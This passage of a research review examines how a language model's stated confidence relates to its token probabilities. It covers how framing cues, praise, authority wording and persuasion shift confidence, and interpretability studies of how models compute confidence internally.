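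These problems affect multiple-choice questions less because the answer is a single letter and the prompt already asks for one. For four of the models, the average change in the ECE gap on these questions was 0.027. The gap was much less stable for Qwen3.5-9B, with an average change of 0.148 on one question set and 0.343 on the other.

### Token confidence with and without the manipulation

An authority cue or an injected instruction also changes the text before the answer, so it can affect token confidence. A study that uses token confidence measured after a manipulated prompt as a fixed reference could therefore miss much of the manipulation's effect. Kim and Kang didn't test such manipulations, but their results are a strong reason to measure token confidence with both the clean and the manipulated prompt.

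Let $x_0$ be the clean prompt, $x_1$ the manipulated one, $a$ an answer the model gives under both, $s_1$ the confidence it states under $x_1$, and $t(a\mid x)$ the token confidence of $a$ after prompt $x$. Then there are two divergences,

$$D_{\text{manip}}=s_1-t(a\mid x_1),\qquad D_{\text{clean}}=s_1-t(a\mid x_0),$$

and $D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{manip}}$ equals the change in token confidence. Here is an invented example:

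| | Clean prompt | Manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Token confidence in the same answer | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The divergence between stated and token confidence was 0.10 before the manipulation and 0.05 after it. A researcher who reads both scores under the manipulated prompt might conclude that stated confidence had become more faithful to the model's probabilities. Measured against the clean token confidence, however, the divergence tripled to 0.30. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the manipulation raised both scores, by almost the same amount in log-odds (1.35 for stated confidence and 1.33 for token confidence). If token confidence had stayed at 0.60, both divergences would be 0.30.

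The clean prompt should be the original prompt with only the manipulation removed. A bare question would also drop the other instructions, which has a large effect of its own. The model should also give the answer under both prompts, since otherwise the prompt that produced it has an advantage. Replacing the manipulation with a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much adding any text changes token confidence.

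Asad and colleagues took a step in this direction when they re-scored finished answers without the instruction that had produced them. That check covered stated belief and P(True), but not the token probabilities of the answer itself. (Their persuasive prompts barely changed token confidence in the original context.)

In Tran's conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell by an average of 0.10 when the user only asked for the answer again, while the length-normalized token score rose by 0.14 and P(True) rose by 0.007. Only 5 of 200 answers changed between right and wrong. The first answer was already in the conversation when the token score was measured again, and Tran attributes the rise to how fluently the model repeats itself.

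Persuasion reversed which measure ranked answers better. These are the results before and after a message that argued for a wrong answer:

| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized token score | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

The model could change its answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context on a fixed answer. The exact pattern also appeared only in Qwen2.5-7B, and stated confidence didn't fall consistently in the other model families. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) also reports that calibration gets worse over persuasive conversations.

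### Stated confidence in supplied answers

Stated confidence also depends on its context, including how the answer is written. Kim and Kang tested this by placing an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and letting the model write only the probability. They didn't tell the model where the answer came from.

| Comparison | Difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Standard form of a correct answer, minus another accepted form | +0.114 |
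| Correct answer, minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| The model's own wrong answer, minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Correct answer, minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |

Switching to another accepted form of the correct answer thus changed confidence more than replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. The comparison of forms used only trivia questions, where confidence in right and wrong answers differed by 0.074. When the researchers supplied the less common form of the correct answer, confidence was 0.019 higher for the wrong answers. The standard form matched the models' own correct answers 77% of the time and the less common form 18%, so the models may have been responding to familiar wording.

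The models' stated confidence depended at least partly on the answer, averaging only 0.183 when the answer came from an unrelated question. Models could reject answers that plainly didn't fit, but were much worse at rejecting plausible wrong ones.

To vary who appeared to have given an answer, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options from multiple-choice questions in either the model's earlier reply or the user's message. They then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. On average, the model stated a percentage 18.1 points higher when the option was in its reply than when it was in the user's message, and P(True) was 15.8 points higher. On a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 26.8 points.

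Every option appeared in both positions, so its position gave no evidence about whether it was correct. The answer text was also the same, which makes this one of the best-controlled demonstrations of confidence steering. On the percentage scale, the effect ranged from 1.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. The experiment used all four options, three of them wrong, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers.

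The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This lowered the ECE of stated percentages by an average of 0.179. As with the very cautious prompt, much of this improvement could come from lowering overconfident scores, so it doesn't show that the models became better at telling right options from wrong ones.

### Agreement across 30 models

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between stated and token confidence much more widely, in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on ten tasks. In eight of the tasks, the model chose from a fixed list of options. It stated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this with the probability of the option it chose. They separately measured the correlation between the two scores, the distance between them, and the ECE of stated confidence.

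Across individual questions, the average correlation between stated and token confidence was 0.135, so one score explained less than 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers averaged both scores within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.483. Much of that correlation comes from instruction-tuned models scoring higher on both measures than base models. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was −0.005.

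Ni and colleagues had found the same contrast. For ChatGPT on Google queries, the rank correlation between stated and token confidence was 0.22 across single answers, but 0.95 after they sorted the answers by token confidence and averaged them within ten groups. A program that decides whether to show an answer needs the two measures to agree on single answers, and the group averages are weak evidence of that.

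Part of the weak correlation comes from stated scores bunching together, which also affected the Qwen2.5 audit. Zhang and colleagues found that more varied stated scores went with higher correlations, but also with larger gaps between stated and token confidence. Instruction tuning went with a higher average correlation (0.172 against 0.118, not statistically significant), but also with a higher ECE (0.287 against 0.191).

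For the other two tasks, the models wrote free-form answers, and the researchers replaced option probabilities with semantic entropy. To compute it, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how evenly the model's probability spread over the groups. Across ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation between stated confidence and low semantic entropy ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions, but only from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage.

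### Example scores, praise and criticism

Prompts that ask for confidence often include a worked example with a score. The example concerns a different question, so its score is no evidence about the new answer, but it still affects the score the model states. Zhang and colleagues varied the scores in such examples for three models and three tasks. The base models saw two examples, and both task performance and the correlation between stated and token confidence were best when the two example scores were close but not equal, such as 5 and 6. Equal example scores made the models' stated scores cluster, and a very high example score pushed them towards 8 to 10.

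The researchers then used the best settings in their main experiments. The average correlation of 0.135 therefore comes from prompts they had chosen partly for good agreement, and an untuned prompt might produce a lower one. The example scores also affected task performance, so they must have changed some answers as well as the confidence in them.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues put a short remark before the task. Some remarks praised the model ("You are a genius"), some said that its earlier answers were wrong, and some were irrelevant. A separate version told the model to make its stated confidence reflect the softmax probabilities from its final layer, which are the token probabilities themselves. These are averages over eight tasks and three models, with three wordings for each kind of remark:

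| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.428 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.612 | 0.146 |
| Approval | 8.807 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.654 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to report softmax probabilities | 8.396 | 0.223 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence and lowered its correlation with token confidence, and the changes were statistically significant. On a ten-point scale, stated confidence rose by 0.38 with praise, 0.18 with criticism and 0.23 with irrelevant remarks. With the irrelevant remarks as the control, the extra effect of praise was 0.15 points, and criticism seems to have had no extra effect. Zhang and colleagues compared each kind of remark only with the unmodified prompt, so it is unclear whether the extra effect of praise is statistically reliable.

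The experiment also didn't hold the answers fixed, so new answers may explain some of the rise in stated confidence and some of the fall in its correlation with token confidence. Scores bunching near the top of the scale could also lower the correlation. Both scores came from the prompt that included the remark, and the results don't include mean token confidence for each kind of remark. The experiment shows that praise and filler can raise average stated confidence, but not whether token confidence changed. The researchers suggest asking about a completed answer as a next step.

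The instruction to report softmax probabilities did not significantly change mean confidence or the correlation, which was slightly lower than with no instruction. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model cannot access the probability distribution over its answer when it states its confidence in words. That would explain the result, but the model might instead have some of this information and not know how to follow the instruction.

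### Why neither score is the true uncertainty

The fixed-answer results are evidence against treating token confidence as the model's belief and stated confidence as a distorted report of it. Asking for a short guess raised token confidence from 0.19 to 0.56, which shouldn't happen if token confidence were the model's belief in an answer. Token confidence measures how probable a string of words is in its context, so it can be high for a falsehood if the context has already led the model to write one. Stated confidence isn't a direct measure of belief either, since it varies with the scale, the form of the answer and who appears to have given it.

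Agreement between stated and token confidence doesn't show that either is right. On a task where models had to pick the humorous misspelling of a famous name, Zhang and colleagues found fairly low accuracy but a high correlation between the two measures. They suggest that both may have depended on how familiar the spelling looked.

Both kinds of confidence can be checked against correctness, but only over groups of answers, and the result also depends on how the answers are graded. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of accepting answers that contained it, the ECE gap changed by an average of 0.181 in the bare context and 0.005 in the Guess slot. The stricter rule lowered accuracy, which in the bare context usually brought it closer to token confidence and further from stated confidence. In the Guess slot, both scores were already above accuracy, so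 both errors grew by about the same amount. Recalibrating token confidence with known answers doesn't remove its dependence on context, because a correction fitted in one context made considerably worse predictions in the other.

An imperfect confidence score can still improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, accuracy was 78.3%, up from 73.1% with unweighted votes. The unweighted votes came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the difference in prompts may account for some of the gain.

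Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, combine both scores for models that read images as well as text. They predict the probability that an answer is correct as

$$\hat q=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_j w_j\phi_j\Bigr),\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The features $\phi_j$ include the log-odds of token confidence $p$, of stated confidence $s$, and of their agreement, $\exp(-|p-s|^2/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how quickly agreement falls as the scores separate. The weights are learned from questions with known answers. Agreement can only raise the prediction, even when both scores are low, though the other features then pull it down.

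If steering raised only stated confidence, pushing it above token confidence, the drop in agreement would offset some of the rise in the combined score. But if it raised both and brought them closer together, as in the invented example, all three features would rise, and so would the combined score.

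## Studies of how models produce stated confidence internally

A model usually states its confidence after it has written its answer, so anything that affects only the later step can change the stated confidence without changing the answer. How easily this happens depends on how the model produces the number. Across single answers, stated confidence correlates only weakly with the answer's token probabilities, which suggests that models don't simply read it off those probabilities. Several research teams have looked inside open-weight models for the computation that produces stated confidence.

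### How researchers test a model's internals

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it over dozens of layers. In each layer, blocks called MLPs process each token's activation separately, and attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it.

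A linear probe is a formula that predicts something, such as stated confidence, from an activation $h$:

$$\hat c=w\cdot h+b$$

Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on some examples and test the formula on others. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it.

To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation and see what happens to the output. In activation steering, they subtract the average activation on low-confidence examples from the average on high-confidence ones and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

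$$h'=h+\alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{high}}-\bar h_{\text{low}})$$

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. If the output moves towards the output of the source run, the activation carries something the output depends on. Ablation replaces an activation with an average, which removes whatever was specific to the example. These interventions could also change the output by disrupting the model, so good experiments repeat them at other tokens or with random directions for comparison.

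### Reading off a probability or evaluating the answer

The two main accounts of stated confidence are that it is a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer, and that it comes from a separate evaluation of the finished answer that draws on other information. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these accounts in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. They also examined whether the model evaluates its answer only when asked for its confidence, or while processing the answer, storing the result for later.

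Their prompt shows the question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a newline. Then it asks for one of ten confidence classes and ends with "Confidence:". The newline comes before the request, so its activation can't depend on the request. These are the effects on stated confidence of interventions at each token:

| Token | Steering | Patching and ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | No effect | No effect |
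| First answer token | No effect | Not reported |
| Last answer token | Effective | Not reported |
| Newline after the answer | Effective, most at layers 21–25 | Partial effect |
| Next token after the newline | No effect | No effect |
| Final colon, before the confidence | Effective, most at layers 30–35 | Near-complete recovery from patching, partial disruption from ablation |

In the patching test, the researchers first replaced the answer tokens with averages, which dropped stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's original activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none.

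The swap experiment is the most directly relevant to confidence steering. The researchers copied the newline's activation from a question with low stated confidence into a run on a question with high stated confidence, and vice versa. Stated confidence moved towards that of the question the activation came from, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so disrupting the run does not alone explain the shift.

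The researchers traced how information about the answer reaches the confidence rating by blocking attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed about 21%, and blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20%. The newline thus seems to collect information from the answer, and the final colon retrieves it.

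Confidence information can also travel by routes other than the newline. With the longer prompt, blocking the link from the final colon to the newline had no effect, probably because the information also passed through the instructions in between. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, ablating the newline had no more effect than the control, and probes found similar information in the reasoning itself. The evaluation also may not be automatic, because the prompt opens by presenting an answer as one the model gave earlier, which could encourage the model to evaluate it before any request for confidence appears.

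Probes helped show that the newline's activation contains information about stated confidence beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the mean, minimum and maximum log probability, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The newline's activation at layer 40 explained a further 38%. Noise in the ratings can't explain the weak link to token probabilities, because the model's ratings of the same answers under two different prompts correlated at 0.63.

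These results favour the evaluation account, but they don't show that Gemma evaluates its answers well. Some of the extra 38% could reflect familiar wording, which can raise stated confidence without making an answer more likely to be right. Stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's mean log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so whatever else went into Gemma's ratings didn't improve the prediction.

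### Components that inflate stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that make models confident in wrong answers. They tested the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 on three question sets. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Just before the rating, the researchers measured the model's preference for high numbers over low ones:

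$$M=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal H}z_c-\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal L}z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the raw score (logit) of the first token of the number $c$, $\mathcal H$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99, and $\mathcal L$ contains six from 0 to 30.

The researchers then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and kept the cases in which $M$ fell sharply. They used these cases to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the inflated confidence. Each model had more than 500,000 connections, and removing the 3,000 highest-ranked ones eliminated 74% to 79% of $M$ on the two sets where they report this test. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers.

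Next, they intervened on the ten highest-ranked components while the model rated its confidence in all its answers, right or wrong. Ablation replaced each component's output with its average from prompts containing correct answers. Steering subtracted an overconfidence direction, and the last column gives the result for the best strength they tried.

| Questions and model | ECE, no intervention | ECE, ablation | ECE, best steering |
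|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| PopQA, Llama | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| NQOpen, Qwen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| NQOpen, Llama | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| MMLU, Llama | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

These interventions changed stated confidence but not the answers, which were already fixed. A lower ECE does not show that stated confidence became more informative, because subtracting a constant from overconfident scores would also lower ECE, and the researchers report no AUROC. They do report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. On MMLU, steering lowered Qwen's Brier score from 0.310 to 0.263 at best. Qwen got 62.5% of those questions right, so stating 62.5% every time would have given a better score of 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. A standard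 method that fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy also had a lower ECE than either intervention in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, though it needs answers with known labels.

The components respond to which answer the model gave much more than to whether it is correct. On PopQA, replacing Qwen's wrong answer with the correct one lowered $M$ by 8.50 on average, while replacing it with a different but plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.71. The same ten components ranked highest in both cases. The researchers had selected these cases because confidence fell when they replaced the answer, so the size of the drop isn't typical. But the similarity between the two drops is hard to explain if the components detect whether an answer is correct.

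Zhao and colleagues also repeated the search with three rewordings of the confidence question, using only Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA:

| Confidence question | Mean change in $M$ | Top-ten components shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

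Chance can't explain this overlap. Even if nine of the top ten were always MLP blocks, as they were in the original PopQA ranking, two random selections from the model's 36 blocks would share only about two. Still, rewording replaced up to four of the ten components, and two of the rewordings roughly halved the change in $M$. A correction that targets components found with one wording may therefore work less well with another.

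### Whether one mechanism is enough

Some evidence against a single mechanism comes from the same experiments. In another group of cases, replacing a wrong answer with the correct one raised Qwen's confidence. None of the ten components most responsible for this increase were among the ten behind inflated confidence.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested whether the same internal features control different ways of expressing uncertainty. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box, where the model should be certain only if the story rules out two of the boxes. When a story left the answer uncertain, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it could express uncertainty with words such as "might", 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from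 1 to 5.

The researchers used transcoders, which break the work of an MLP block into many simpler features, and identified the 20 features that contributed most to uncertain wording. They then strengthened those features in the cases where the model had been wrongly certain:

| How the model expressed uncertainty | Wrongly certain cases | Cases corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
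| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the features generalise across all three settings, but one correction in 241 is practically no effect on scores. The researchers note that the model already gave a score of 5 an average probability of 0.95 in these cases. A small effect could lower the expected score without changing the most likely one, so scores may share some of the mechanism. The numeric prompt was also ambiguous, because it asked for confidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question but didn't include an answer. A 5 could mean that the model was sure the answer couldn't be determined.

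The experiment shows that controlling hedging words isn't enough to control numeric confidence, but it doesn't prove that the model produces numeric confidence through a separate mechanism. The researchers also chose the features for their effect on words such as "might" and "could", so the comparison favored verbal hedging, and they tested only one small model.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

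If stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation, it may measure something other than the chance of being right. That would fit Kumaran's finding that it predicts abstention better than correctness. But the same pattern could appear if stated confidence measured only correctness and the model withheld every answer below some confidence level. To test this, he removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. Across eight combinations of non-reasoning model and question set, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). When he instead removed the part of token confidence that stated confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

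Kumaran interprets stated confidence as partly a report of readiness to commit. This fits the experiments in which models gave separate scores for belief and commitment, but the part attributed to readiness could also be an error. If a model overrates an answer for no good reason, and the same mistake affects both its rating and its later decision, that part of its stated confidence will predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct.

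Probes in Gemma 4 31B showed that the model's later decision about whether to abstain was largely present as soon as it had answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. At layer 38, a probe predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, while the probe for correctness reached about 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, as unrelated directions would be. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar finding by Miao and Ungar that models represent calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions.

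Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along a direction built from stated confidence, after removing its overlap with the direction for token confidence. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention. The part specific to token confidence also affected abstention, so the decision to abstain depends on both kinds of confidence. The experiment measured decisions, so it doesn't show whether the steering would have changed the model's stated confidence.

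In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence predicted abstention independently of token confidence in all four models, so it is not just a manner of speaking. Activations just before Gemma 3 27B answered explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence and 58% in its token confidence. They predicted each measure mostly independently of the other, which suggests that both draw on a richer internal state. In the trivia experiments, the colon before the answer had little connection to stated confidence, but in this study the prompt listed the options, so the model could evaluate them before choosing.

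That study's causal evidence is about token confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. But the steering direction was based on the difference between the probability of the best answer and that of the option to abstain, so it partly encodes the choice between answering and abstaining. The experiment therefore doesn't show that changing stated confidence would change behaviour.

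*Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a confident or doubtful sentence into models' reasoning and recorded whether they then answered by themselves or delegated the problem to a tool. Across 18 combinations of open-weight model and task, the delegation rate was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher after a doubtful sentence than after a confident one. Whether a model's decision changed on a given problem was only weakly related to whether it could solve that problem unaided.

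### Internal directions for authority cues

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (September 2026), Shih, Winnicki and Cao traced how the authority of a claim's wording affects a model's choice of answer. They gave models a false claim worded with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority (an "unverified rumor" that it is purple). The model then named the colour of the grass, following either the claim or its own knowledge.

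The researchers found an authority direction by comparing activations for the two kinds of wording when the claim was true. They then exchanged the values along this direction between matched prompts with false claims, across several layers. If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the rates at which the model follows the claim with high and low authority, and $p'_H$ and $p'_L$ are the rates after the exchange,

$$\text{gap closure}=\frac{(p'_L-p_L)+(p_H-p'_H)}{p_H-p_L}$$

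Gap closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, and close to zero for random directions. A value of 100% would mean that the two kinds of prompt had the same effect, and 200% would mean that they had completely swapped effects. In Qwen, the effect of each kind of prompt therefore moved about a third of the way towards that of the other on average. The direction carries part of the effect of authority, but much of that effect must pass through something else.

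The direction was also fairly specific to the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from materials. On facts about countries and US states, probes could tell high authority from low almost perfectly, but changing the direction in a single layer hardly affected the answer.

First-person claims of certainty had very little effect on Qwen's answers. Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed the share of answers that followed the claim by only about 0.01, and steering with a direction learned from this contrast also had little effect. Source credibility, cited evidence and consensus all had stronger effects. A speaker's claim to be certain may matter less than the apparent quality of the source, at least in this model and on these simple questions. The models never stated their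 confidence, so wording that expresses certainty could still affect stated confidence.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced several cues that point to a wrong answer, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer from the model itself. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight attention heads to the values they have without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the resulting answer changes. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

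The researchers also measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option, which captures shifts too small to change the answer. In 12 of 13 tests, this effect grew during the final stage of reinforcement learning, without a reliable change in confidence on the questions without cues. Models can therefore become more susceptible to cues without first becoming less confident. But these measurements use the token probabilities of the options, and the attention heads responsible for those probabilities may not affect stated confidence.

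### The experiment that would connect them

None of these studies held the answer fixed while tracing a framing cue's effect on stated confidence to particular components. The authority and wrong-answer studies traced how cues affected the model's answers, not its stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues reworded the confidence question but searched for components separately under each wording. Their results show that similar components matter under each wording, but not that these components produce the effect of the rewording. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues explicitly leave open whether telling a model to respond "confidently" would change its evaluation at the newline or only the later step that turns that evaluation into a rating.

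A separate computation makes confidence steering possible, but a framing cue doesn't necessarily act through it. Text after the newline, such as a different rating scale, can't change the newline's activation, so its effect must come later. A system prompt or retrieved document comes before the answer, so it could affect the evaluation, the rating step or both.

Patching could distinguish these routes. A researcher would fix the answer and record stated confidence without the cue ($c_0$) and with it ($c_1$). The next step would be to run the prompt with the cue again, but copy in the newline's activation from the run without it, which gives $c_{\text{patch}}$. The share of the cue's effect that disappears is

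$$s=\frac{c_1-c_{\text{patch}}}{c_1-c_0}$$

In an invented example, the cue raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.90. If patching lowers it to 0.75, then $s$ is 0.75, and most of the effect depends on the newline. If patching lowers it only to 0.89, $s$ is 0.05, and most of the effect bypasses the newline. The effect could still depend on an evaluation stored at other tokens, so the researcher would have to patch those too. Patching the final colon in a late layer would be much less informative, because almost everything that affects the rating passes through it.
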